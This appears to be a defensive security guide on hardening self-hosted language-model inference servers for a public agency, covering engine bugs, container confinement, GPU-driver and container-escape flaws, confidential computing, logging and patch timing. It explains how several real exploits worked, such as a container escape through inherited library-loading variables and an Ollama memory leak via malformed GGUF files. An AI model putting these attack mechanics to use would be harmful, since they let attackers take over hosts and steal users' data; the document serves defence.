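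The paper describes this as a 1,361-fold delay, but the two medians give a factor of about 1,550. The experiment used a small model, and the ratio might be lower with a larger, slower one. If the agency's large model normally took 300 ms, for example, a wait of 18.8 seconds would be a 63-fold delay. The experiment doesn't show how long the wait would be with such a model, but even a much shorter wait would disrupt work.

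The attacker's requests created extra work for the CPU, and the operating system repeatedly interrupted the process that schedules all requests. The GPU wasn't the bottleneck. Fairer queues inside vLLM wouldn't have helped, because they depend on the same process. Limiting each user to one request at a time wouldn't have helped either. The researchers withheld the exact parameters but call the attack "multi-completion interference", which suggests that a low limit on `n`, the number of completions per request, would help.

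The delayed crash affected SGLang with LoRA adapters, small sets of add-on weights that let one model serve several specialised purposes. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. A set of 53 events then crashed a newly started server in about ten seconds. Each request was valid on its own, but together they made SGLang lose track of which adapters it had loaded. The server kept answering requests for a while before it crashed, so the last log entries didn't show the cause.

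*Submit #828086* (Zyz3366, 2026) reports that the server stays unresponsive until someone restarts it. OSV's *SGLang Inference HTTP Endpoint lora_manager.py assertion* lists a proposed fix that was still awaiting acceptance. The agency doesn't use SGLang or adapters, but operators who do should set up automatic restarts.

GRIEF tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1, so newer versions may have fixed these flaws or introduced others. Finding so many in a few hours suggests that more remain.

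### How far to separate users

The agency can combine several measures:

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway forwards only permitted fields | Costly parameters and hostile schemas | New applications need approval | Send `n` = 2 and a small schema, and check that the engine receives neither |
| No fetching of media links | Request forgery through image links | Users have to upload files | Send a link to an internal test server, and check that its log stays empty |
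| Token limits for each user | One person using most of the capacity | Large jobs take longer | Exceed the limit with a test account, and check that other users' response times stay normal |
| Cache salt for each department | Timing leaks between departments | More memory, slower first requests | Compare response times between two test accounts |
| Separate server for sensitive work | Leaks and mix-ups between the groups | More hardware and maintenance | Try to reach it with another group's key |

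When testing media links, the reviewer should check the test server's log even if the engine returns an error, because the engine may fetch a file before rejecting it. If links from some domains are allowed, the reviewer should also try an allowed link that redirects to the internal test server.

Rate limits should count tokens as well as requests, since a request can contain one sentence or a hundred pages. The gateway should count the tokens in both the prompt and the answer, and limit how many requests each person can run at once. Someone who summarises thousands of letters at the end of the month will need a higher limit or a scheduled time at night.

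A separate server is the only measure in the table that also protects the personnel department from unknown bugs in the engine's shared memory. But if the agency reserved one of its two servers for personnel, everyone else would have half the capacity and neither group would have a backup.

Running two copies of the engine on one server, each with two GPUs, is cheaper but leaves little memory for conversations. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB for its weights. Four 80 GB GPUs leave at most 180 GB for the cache, but two leave only 20 GB, enough for about six conversations of 10,000 tokens. Both copies would also depend on the same operating system.

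A workstation with one GPU and a smaller model is probably the best option for the personnel department. The smaller model's answers may be worse, and the administrators will have another machine to patch, but the department has few users and its prompts are among the most sensitive in the agency. The other departments can share the two large servers, with a separate cache salt for each department. A larger organisation can likewise give each level of sensitivity its own servers.

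To test the salts, a reviewer needs two accounts in different departments and 50 pairs of random texts, each about 2,000 tokens long. For each pair, the reviewer sends one text from the first account, then sends both texts from the second account in random order and records the time to first token for each. With the figures used earlier, a shared cache would make the first token arrive about 400 ms sooner for the repeated text. If the salts work, neither text should be consistently faster.

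All requests in the test have to go to the same server, because spreading them over both servers may hide a leak. The reviewer should first run the test with two accounts in the same department, where the repeated text should be processed faster. If it isn't, the test can't detect a shared cache, and finding no speedup between departments doesn't show that their caches are separate.

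## Confining the server so that a break-in stays small

Suppose someone with a caseworker's stolen password sends one of the agency's servers a request that exploits an unknown flaw in vLLM, and can now run commands inside the engine. The attacker can read the prompts and answers on that server, because the engine has to read them. Confinement can't prevent that, but it determines whether the attacker can also take control of the machine, steal the passwords and get into the agency's network.

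The commands in the documentation are a poor starting point. According to vLLM's *Using Docker*, the official image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root, the account with all rights, "for backward compatibility". The quick-start command shares the host's memory channels with the container, passes in a Hugging Face token and mounts the user's Hugging Face folder. The version for AMD GPUs turns off a filter on system calls, and the version for Intel GPUs uses `--privileged`, which removes most of the barriers between the container and the host. The command in LMCache's *Docker deployment* gives the container access to the host's whole network. Administrators copy these commands because they work at the first attempt on most machines, so they often end up in production.

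### Account, container and files

The engine should run under an account with no special rights. In an ordinary Docker setup, root inside the container is also root on the host, so an attacker who gains root in the container and escapes it controls the machine. vLLM's image contains an account without special rights, which the administrator selects with `--user 2000:0`. OpenVINO's server uses such an account by default.

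*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a stricter setup for llama.cpp at the security company Synacktiv. The setup uses Podman, a container program that doesn't need root. The engine runs as user 1000 inside the container, which maps to user 101000 on the host, an account with almost no rights. The `NoNewPrivileges` setting also stops the engine from gaining rights by starting a program with higher privileges.

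The container should hold only the engine and its libraries. Intel's *Security: network, tokens, and cache mounts* describes a serving image that has no shell, the program that runs typed commands. Leaving out the shell slows an attack but doesn't stop it, because an attacker inside a Python program can use Python to do much of what a shell would allow. Administrators also lose their usual tools for finding faults.

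A read-only file system protects more because it stops an attacker from altering the model's weights or planting one of the Python startup files described earlier. Restarting the container then removes whatever the attacker left in memory. vLLM needs one exception, a writable folder where it stores compiled code to speed up later starts. It loads these files without checking them, as mentioned earlier, so an attacker who plants code there could return after every restart. The agency can prevent this by keeping the folder in temporary memory, but vLLM will start more slowly because it has to recompile the model each time.

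The container doesn't need access to the host's shared memory either. vLLM's processes need shared memory to split a model over several GPUs, but the administrator can give the container its own with `--shm-size`.

### System calls

A program uses system calls to get files, memory and connections from the operating system's kernel. Linux has several hundred of these calls, and an engine needs only some of them. Docker's standard filter, which uses a kernel feature called seccomp, blocks many of the dangerous ones, so the agency mainly has to leave it on. AppArmor, another Linux feature, limits which files and devices a program may use. Senges points out that AppArmor also records every refused attempt in the kernel's log.

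Seccomp filters do little to protect the GPU driver. Programs send GPU commands through a general-purpose system call named `ioctl`, with the details in a block of memory that seccomp can't inspect. The model can't run without this call, so the filter has to allow it, which leaves the driver exposed.

### Secrets and cloud credentials

vLLM's security guide advises administrators to supply credentials through a secrets manager or a mounted file instead of environment variables. That keeps them away from some other programs, but an attacker inside the engine can read any file that the engine can. It is safer for the engine not to have the secret at all.

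The server needs the Hugging Face token only to download models. Intel suggests that a separate container hold the token and download the model, so the serving container never has it. The agency copies approved models from its isolated machine, so its servers don't need a token either. Mounting a personal Hugging Face folder can still give the server a token, because the folder may contain the token file from an earlier login.

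The engine has to hold one secret, the key it uses to check requests from the gateway. Each server should have its own key, so that a key stolen from one doesn't give access to another. The reverse proxy should hold the TLS certificate's private key and run under a different account from the engine's.

On a rented cloud machine, the administrator should attach no cloud permissions to the server and block the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, from the container. Amazon's newer metadata service doesn't help here, because an attacker who can run code can request the token it requires.

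### Outgoing connections

The gateway opens the connection to the engine and receives the answer over it. The engine never has to open a connection itself, so the firewall can block any attempt to do so. In Synacktiv's setup, the container has no network, and a reverse proxy passes requests to llama.cpp through a socket file on the same machine. The agency can get a similar result for vLLM with an internal container network that has no route outside and includes only the engine and the proxy.

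The rule also has to cover DNS lookups, since an attacker can hide data in the names being looked up. The host's own services need a few exceptions, such as access to the package mirror, the time server and the log server, but these exceptions should not apply to the container.

Without outgoing connections, the attacker can't download more tools, search the agency's databases or send files to a server on the internet. An attacker with a valid account can still get data out by making the engine put other people's prompts in the answers to the attacker's own requests. The gateway's token limits slow this down but don't prevent it.

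### What a GPU adds

A container shares the host's kernel, and the NVIDIA driver is a large part of that kernel on a GPU server. On Synacktiv's machine, the main driver module took up about 16 MB. A container with GPU access can send commands directly to this code, so a flaw in it may let an attacker take over the host, whichever account the engine runs under. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display drivers for Windows and Linux, 63 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

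Senges found that every account on the machine could open the GPU's device files by default, and restricted access to the accounts that needed it. CUDA, NVIDIA's usual computing software, doesn't start without one of these files, `nvidia-uvm`, which covers the memory of all GPUs in the machine. Two teams with separate GPUs in one server therefore still share this part of the driver.

llama.cpp can avoid `nvidia-uvm` by using Vulkan, a general graphics interface, instead of CUDA. In Senges's tests, CUDA processed prompts 2 to 9% faster, while the speed of generating text was practically the same. That is a cheap trade for a small team, but vLLM relies on CUDA on NVIDIA hardware, so the agency can't make it.

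Fast network cards can bypass a server's firewall by using RDMA (remote direct memory access), which moves data directly between the memories of two machines. The data doesn't pass through the part of the operating system that applies the firewall's rules. NVIDIA's `nvidia-peermem` module lets some cards do this with GPU memory. The agency's servers don't exchange model data, so the administrators can block the module. A ministry that needs RDMA has to control this traffic at the switch or rely on the separate network described earlier.

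GPU memory can also keep old data, because freeing a block only marks it as available and its contents stay until something overwrites them. The GGUF bug mentioned earlier could return this leftover data within a single engine. Drivers are supposed to clear memory before another program gets it, but an administrator can't easily check that. Before giving the personnel department's GPU to someone else, the agency should stop the engine and switch the machine off.

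### Container escapes in 2025 and 2026

Several known container escapes used flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the best documented one, CVE-2025-23266, which has a CVSS score of 9.0. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. This helper inherited the environment variables set in the container image, including one that tells Linux to load a chosen library into a program first. The helper's working folder was also the container's own. A malicious image could therefore supply both the library and the instruction to load it, and its code ran as root on the host.

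NVIDIA fixed this flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8, and administrators who couldn't upgrade could disable the helper. The Hacker News (2025) cites Wiz's figure that 37% of cloud environments had vulnerable installations. The attacker needs control of the image before the container starts, so someone who breaks into a running engine can't use the flaw from there. The flaw matters most for companies that run their customers' containers. The agency would have been at risk mainly from a poisoned image, which is another reason to refer to images by digest.

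An earlier escape, CVE-2024-0132, took two attempts to fix. iThome's *容器逃逸* notes that Wiz published the details in February 2025, after the first update had left a gap, tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359. An administrator who had installed the first update would have believed the problem was fixed while that gap remained.

The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a race condition, in which something changes after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. The flaw could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat offers no practical workaround. Amazon released the fix for Amazon Linux on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026).

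Security researchers found CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, but criminals have since attacked GPU drivers too. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to get into containers at its Gwangju site and install malware. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the attackers reached a container first, and that malicious code was later found on hypervisors, the programs that keep customers' virtual machines apart. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) adds that some customers' machines had communicated with outside addresses, though NHN Cloud hadn't confirmed any theft of personal data.

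NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the updates of 30 September would have stopped the attack. The incident is still good evidence that GPU drivers should be patched urgently. Many administrators don't update them as long as the model runs, because an update requires a restart and sometimes a new version of CUDA.

### When a virtual machine is worth it

Wiz argues that containers aren't a strong barrier and that services shared by several customers need at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. If it is assigned a whole GPU, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, and an attacker who exploits the driver gains control of that kernel, not the host's. Sharing one GPU among several virtual machines requires extra NVIDIA software on the host, and the September bulletin listed a critical flaw in that software.

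Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw let a virtual machine read the host's memory in the live service of Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers also ran code on the host, but only in laboratory tests.

Hardware can also fail. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that reads the same locations in GPU memory so often that neighbouring bits change. The researchers got past the memory's error correction and gained root access on the host. They demonstrated the attack on one type of workstation GPU, and attackers currently have far easier methods.

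Synacktiv chose containers because virtual machines with GPUs are somewhat slower and harder to manage and upgrade. Containers are a reasonable choice for the agency too, as long as each GPU server runs only the engine, its proxy and the tools for monitoring them. An attacker who escapes from the container then gains little beyond the proxy's private key and a better position in the network. A virtual machine is more useful where one server runs models for groups that mustn't see each other's data.

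### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses the processor and the GPU to protect data from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never has, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with that virtual machine. Before sending any data, the customer can request an attestation, a report signed by the hardware about the software it has loaded.

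This protects a customer who rents a GPU server against a curious administrator at the provider or an attacker who has taken over the provider's host. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on the agency's engine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the virtual machine holds the sensitive data and controls the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. The provider can also still switch the machine off, since NVIDIA's design doesn't cover availability.

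Confidential computing doesn't fully protect against someone with physical access to the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits on a server's memory connection and records the traffic. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which let them work out a secret signing key. They then forged attestations and ran a chat program for language models without any protection, while it passed NVIDIA's check. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Customers therefore still have to trust the provider's staff and the security of its buildings.

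The cost in speed depends heavily on the setup:

| Measurement | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4 to 8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15 to 17% less throughput, 22 to 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | Four B200 | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned, answers of 256 tokens | Four B200 | About 15% less throughput |
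| Asad and Grunseid, SGLang as shipped | One B200 | 35 to 39% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential throughput. Measured against normal throughput, the drops were 15.0% and 17.5%. Their percentages are the right ones for deciding how much extra hardware to buy, and they recommend reserving 15 to 25%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on the newer H200.

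Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work. One step of their test program needed about 181 such handovers and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the whole step once and replayed it as a single unit, the step took only 4% longer in confidential mode.

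Most of the loss on a single GPU is therefore a software problem. But the necessary changes weren't yet standard in the serving engines, and unmodified vLLM lost about 50% in one test. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. This overhead is highest while the model reads the prompt, so long answers spread it over more tokens. For caseworkers who want short summaries of letters, it would be closer to the 15% in the table than to the 1.5%. Confidential mode also blocks the direct network path to GPU memory, which an organisation would lose if it used separate machines to read prompts and generate answers.

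The agency owns its servers, so confidential computing would mainly protect it from its own two administrators, who could still read the gateway's logs. It should work on other protections instead. If it had to process citizens' letters on GPUs rented from a provider it had reason to trust, confidential computing would be worth a 15% loss in performance.

### Noticing a break-in

An inference engine is easier to monitor than most servers because it does the same few things all day. These events deserve an alert:

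- The engine starts a new program, such as a shell or a download tool. vLLM runs compilers while it starts up, so the rule should apply only after that.
- The engine tries to open an outgoing connection. It never needs one, so a single refused attempt is enough.
- Someone changes a `.pth` file, `sitecustomize.py`, the compiled-code folder, a scheduled task or a system service.
- AppArmor refuses access to a file or device that the engine has never used before.
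- The GPUs are busy but the gateway has forwarded no requests, which may mean that a thief is using them.

The server should send these records to another machine immediately, because an attacker with root access can delete local ones. NHN Cloud's logs showed a first attempt on 29 November, a week before the announcement, but the company was still working out when the break-in happened.

None of these alerts would catch an attacker who stays inside the running engine, copies prompts from memory and sends them out in ordinary answers. The gateway might show an account that starts receiving unusually long answers, but a caseworker writing a long report would produce the same pattern.

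Recording every prompt would help an investigator find the request that started the attack. It would also create a record of what each employee asked and a second copy of all the citizens' letters, often less protected than the original files. A stolen log exposes months of conversations, rather than only the current ones that an attacker in the engine can see.

The agency can keep a security log and a prompt log. The security log records the time, account, server, number of tokens, duration and any error code, but no text. The agency can keep it for a year, because attackers sometimes use a stolen key months later, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Prompt logging stays off unless the administrators are investigating a fault, when they should record only the affected accounts, encrypt the file and delete it after a few days. Because the agency keeps so little text, it may never find out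 which letter contained a hidden instruction.

Text can also be exposed outside the logs. A program that crashes may save its whole memory to disk, including prompts and keys, so administrators should turn off these crash dumps. llama.cpp's status page for running requests used to show complete prompts, and Synacktiv disables it.

### One break-in, with and without the layers

The attacker in the table is the one introduced at the beginning of this section, who can run code in the engine on one of the agency's two servers.

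| Layer | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged account | Root in the container, and on the host after many kinds of escape | Few rights on the host unless the attacker also exploits the kernel or driver | Setting folder permissions |
| Read-only files | Can leave a backdoor that survives a restart | A restart removes the attacker's code | Slower starts |
| Filtered system calls | Can attack the whole kernel | Can attack a smaller part of it and the GPU driver | Occasional failures after upgrades |
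| No secrets in the engine | Gets download tokens and cloud keys | Gets one key, which opens only this server | A separate step for downloading models |
| No outgoing connections | Can reach internal databases and the internet | Can send data out only in answers | Exceptions for updates and logs |
| Nothing else on the machine | Gets other services' data after an escape | Finds little of value on the host | More hardware |

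Without any of these layers, the attacker could install a permanent backdoor within minutes and start searching the agency's document stores. All of them together would limit the attacker to reading the prompts that pass through one server and falsifying its answers until the next restart. The agency would still have to treat that as a serious data breach, but it wouldn't have to rebuild its whole network.

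Almost none of these layers slow the model down. Operators leave them out mostly because each one can break something on the first day, with an error message that doesn't name the cause. For example, a folder isn't writable, or a library tries to download a file at startup and can't. Someone trying to get a model running adds `--privileged`, sees that it works, and leaves it in. The agency can avoid this by adding one layer at a time on a test machine and storing the finished start command with its other configuration files.

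If administrators have time for only one change, they should block outgoing connections. This takes a few firewall rules, works against malicious packages and model files as well as hostile requests, and produces the clearest alert.

A reviewer can test the confinement by running a small program inside the engine's container, under the engine's account. The program should try to write to the model folder, look up a domain name, connect to a database and reach the metadata address, and every attempt should fail. It should also list its environment variables, none of which should contain a password. The reviewer should then ask the administrators whether they received an alert, because without one they would also miss a real attacker making the same attempts.

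## Learning of flaws and patching in time

Confinement limits what an attacker can do with a flaw, but the flaw stays until somebody installs a fix. The agency's administrators control only the last part of that process, which usually runs like this:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the project.
2. The maintainers confirm it and write a fix. Both sides keep quiet until the release, an arrangement known as an embargo, which often lasts up to 90 days.
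3. The project releases a fixed version and publishes an advisory.
4. An organisation with the right to assign CVEs gives the flaw a number and publishes a record, which vulnerability scanners then use.
5. Distributors such as Ubuntu check whether their own packages contain the flaw.
6. The administrators notice the advisory, decide how urgent it is, install the new version and restart the server.

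Once the fixed version is public, anyone can compare its code with the previous version and work out what was wrong. A fix released without an advisory therefore helps attackers who watch for code changes more than it helps administrators. Community projects have no binding deadline for any of these steps, and two cases from 2026 show where delays occur.

### Bleeding Llama: 68 days between the fix and the CVE

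Ollama can convert an uploaded GGUF model to a different number format. The file's header gives the size of each tensor, but before version 0.17.1 Ollama didn't check that the file contained that much data. If the header declared a million two-byte numbers and the file held only a thousand, Ollama would read 2,000,000 bytes, only 2,000 of them from the file. The rest would come from whatever was next in its memory.

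Go normally prevents this, but Cullen explains that the conversion code used `unsafe.Slice`, which skips the language's usual checks. Ollama then saved the extra bytes in the new model as if they were weights. The attacker could use the ordinary push function to send that model to their own registry and read the bytes there.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), lists environment variables, API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations among the data at risk. No step of the attack required a login. Dor Attias of the security company Cyera, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, whose output also passes through the server's memory.

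Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives the history of the disclosure. The last date in the table comes from the official record and is three days later than the date Indusface gives.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Attias reports the flaw to Ollama | |
| 25 February | Ollama releases the fix in version 0.17.1 and asks Attias to get the CVE himself | 0 |
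| 26 February | Attias warns Ollama that the release notes don't mention security | 1 |
| 2 March | Attias asks MITRE for a CVE and gets no answer | 5 |
| 26 March | He asks again, with the same result | 29 |
| 26 April | He turns to Echo, another organisation that assigns CVEs | 60 |
| 4 May | Echo publishes the CVE | 68 |

Ollama fixed the flaw in 23 days, which is quick for a project with no obligation to its users. Nearly all of the delay came after the fix. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program from day to day, did not answer the request for a CVE for eight weeks, and Echo then took about a week. Ollama could probably have avoided this delay by publishing an advisory on GitHub, which assigns CVEs for projects' advisories.

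According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the US vulnerability database had the entry on the day Echo published it. Scanners could therefore find the flaw from early May, but for 68 days before that they had no entry to search for. Cullen's notice describes what appears to be the same flaw under another number, CVE-2026-5757, so an administrator may see it twice and be unsure whether one upgrade fixes both.

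Routine updates would have helped during those 68 days, when reading advisories would not have. An administrator who installed the latest Ollama version on the first of every month would have had the fix on 1 March, four days after its release. Routine updates would also have delivered the quiet fix in Hugging Face's transformers library, described earlier.

### llama.cpp: reports closed without a fix

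When Tokarev and Itach, who also work for Cyera, published ten llama.cpp flaws in August 2026, several had no fix. The flaws are mistakes in handling memory. In some, the program keeps using memory after releasing it (a use-after-free). In others, a size calculation overflows, or the program reads or writes past the end of a buffer.

The two most serious flaws involve `--sleep-idle-seconds`, an option of llama.cpp's web server that unloads the model after a period without requests so that several models can take turns on one GPU. When a request arrives, the server checks that the model is loaded and starts reading the text. If the text is long, the idle period can end before the server finishes reading. Another part of the program then releases the model's memory, including the vocabulary for turning text into tokens, but the server keeps using that memory to process the request. An attacker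 who has refilled it can influence what the server does next.

In about one attempt in a hundred, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they had chosen. They didn't get as far as running commands, which would have required getting around the random placement of data in memory. MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) still describes the flaw as remote code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the attacker has to time the attack to a brief moment as the server goes to sleep.

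The ratings differ accordingly. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-43631* (2026) lists 9.2 (critical) on the latest version of CVSS, 8.1 (high) on the previous version, and "medium" from Ubuntu. An operator who has never switched on the sleep option can't be attacked remotely through this flaw.

Cyera sent its first report on 13 July 2025, about an overflow in a function that reserves memory for a batch of tokens. The advisory closed without a fix 176 days later, on 5 January 2026. Two days after that, the researchers reported flaws in the sample code for Android apps. Those reports closed the same day because the project had replaced the code three weeks earlier. That's a fair reason, but many apps had copied the old code, and replacing it upstream doesn't change their copies. The sleep-mode report was filed around April and closed around May, again without a fix.

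GitHub has automatically closed other llama.cpp reports that nobody answered, so a closed report doesn't always mean that a maintainer rejected it. MITRE had issued request numbers for several of the flaws by early November 2025 but never assigned CVEs. Cyera got the CVEs in May 2026 from VulnCheck, a security company that can assign them.

When the researchers checked build b9445 on 1 June, five of the ten flaws still had no fix. These included both sleep-mode flaws, the batch overflow and an overflow when the server restores a saved KV cache.

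The public record for the sleep-mode flaw lists b9060 as the last affected build, apparently because that was the latest one when somebody wrote the entry. A scanner that takes the range literally would report b9445 as safe, although the researchers found the flaw there. llama.cpp has since published more than 3,000 further builds, and some of the five flaws may well be fixed by now. A high build number doesn't prove that, so the operator has to look for the change in the source code or its history.

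Distributors also started late. The CVE appeared on 6 August, and a day later Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) marked the llama.cpp package as "Needs evaluation". At Red Hat, Chamberlain (2026) opened a ticket for a community package on 12 August, noting that the package's volunteers had to find out for themselves whether the flaw affected it.

### The maintainers' side

llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md*, the project's security policy, describes a team of volunteers working on a "reasonable-effort basis". It asks for at least 90 days to prepare a fix, requires a working demonstration of the flaw, and rejects reports written entirely by AI. An earlier version of *SECURITY.md* had accepted AI-generated reports if the sender said so and checked them by hand. The core team now works for Hugging Face, but that doesn't give it a security department.

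On 11 January 2026, six days after the batch report closed, the project merged a change titled *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability*. No public evidence connects it with Cyera's reports. The maintainers have a reasonable case for some limit, since outsiders can't call the batch function directly and developers who use a library can be expected to pass it sensible numbers. Tokarev and Itach themselves advise those developers to check their programs' input. The argument is much weaker for the sleep-mode flaws, where the input comes straight from the network.

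Other projects report the same pressure. In April, the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search for flaws (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). The next day, he wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams", partly because they tried to handle every report in private. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (OpenSSF, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, has a section for maintainers who need to deal with such reports "without being buried by them".

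curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has changed its rules because of this. As Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports, since 26 October it has taken reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people can help. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity. Administrators will therefore read about many minor curl flaws before a fix exists, and so will attackers.

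The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which 4,866 were with maintainers and 217 had a fix.

Poireault gives the fixed share as less than 0.5% of all findings, but 217 of 37,966 is 0.57%. That isn't a fair measure of the maintainers anyway, because most of the findings never reached them. If Anthropic reported the 217 fixed flaws as well as the 4,866 open ones, maintainers had fixed

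217 / (4,866 + 217) ≈ 4.3%

of what they received. The trend is worse than the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state on 8 September and finds 11,813 more findings but only 15 more fixes.

The ledger probably undercounts the fixes. VulnCheck found 442 published CVEs that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft also use the model on their own software, and those fixes don't appear in the ledger.

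Many reports also turn out to be wrong. Of 34 Glasswing reports about curl, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still awaiting a decision. The project therefore had to review 25 reports to find six minor vulnerabilities. Because curl has been examined unusually closely, such reports may be more useful to other projects. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct, and one project's experience can't show which rate is typical.

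According to Stanley, maintainers also use AI to write fixes and advisories. People still need time to check whether a report is true and a fix is safe.

### How many flaws attackers use

Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the source of the count, attributes most of them to searches with AI. It had counted 100,222 by 13 November, an average of 316 new CVEs a day across all software.

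Attackers exploit few of the recorded flaws. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's estimate that about 1.4% of them, or 1,363 in 2026 so far, have been used in real attacks. This share has stayed stable, so the number of exploited flaws has risen with the total. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar result from Google, which found almost 100% more exploitation. Flaws discovered by AI don't seem to be especially attractive to attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that about 1% of these flaws had been exploited.

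Attackers have become faster, though. The median time between a CVE's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using publicly available attack code began within 48 hours of that code's release. The two figures are compatible because the median covers all exploited flaws, most of which never get convenient public code. An administrator usually has weeks to patch, but sometimes less than a day.

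### Wait three days or patch today?

A three-day cooldown would have blocked all the malicious packages described earlier. But the attack on the LMDeploy decoy began 12 and a half hours after the advisory, so an operator who waited three days to install the fix would have been exposed for another 59 and a half hours.

The risk on each side can be estimated roughly. In the two attacks on LiteLLM, the malicious versions were on PyPI for 4.25 hours in total. For someone who installed the latest version at a random moment in 2026, the chance of getting one was

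4.25 / 8,760 ≈ 0.05%.

With 26 upgrades a year, the chance rises to about 1.3%. That is high for an event that exposes all of an organisation's passwords, though LiteLLM was one of the year's worst-hit packages.

For an average flaw, suppose that 1.4% are ever exploited, that half of these are exploited within 80 days, and that the attacks are spread evenly over that time. The chance that anyone anywhere exploits the flaw in the first three days is then

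1.4% × 1/2 × 3/80 ≈ 0.03%.

Attacks probably cluster in the early days, so the true figure may be several times higher. But most of those attacks would hit somebody else, so waiting is the safer choice for an average flaw.

The average is a poor guide to the risk from a flaw that outsiders can reach and that already has public attack code. Attackers are likely to exploit such a flaw within days, so waiting for the cooldown makes no sense. The agency needs a rule for identifying these few cases quickly.

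In its directive of 10 June 2026 for US federal agencies, which Cornelißen recommends as a model for others, CISA asks four questions about a flaw: whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or full control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three in many CVE records. For Bleeding Llama, it noted on the day of publication that there were no known attacks, attackers could automate the attack, and the impact was total. Only the organisation itself can determine whether outsiders can reach its system, and for the agency "outsiders" should include anyone with an ordinary staff computer.

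| What the new version fixes | What to do at once | When to install it |
|---|---|---|
| No known security flaw | Nothing | With the monthly update, after the cooldown |
| A flaw in something that is off or unreachable | Confirm this with a test request | With the monthly update |
| A reachable flaw, with no known attacks or public attack code | Block the affected feature if that is easy | After the cooldown, within a week |
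| A reachable flaw with known attacks or public attack code, or one that gives control to people without an account | Block the feature within hours, or stop the server | Within a day, without the cooldown |

Under this rule, the agency could leave the flaw in vLLM's video decoder until its monthly update, because the agency doesn't accept media. An organisation running a video model for the public would have had to act the same day.

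Blocking the feature often removes the conflict. If the agency can block access to a flaw within an hour, it can let the fix go through the normal cooldown and install it on the fourth day. The rule therefore puts the temporary measure first, even when a patch is available.

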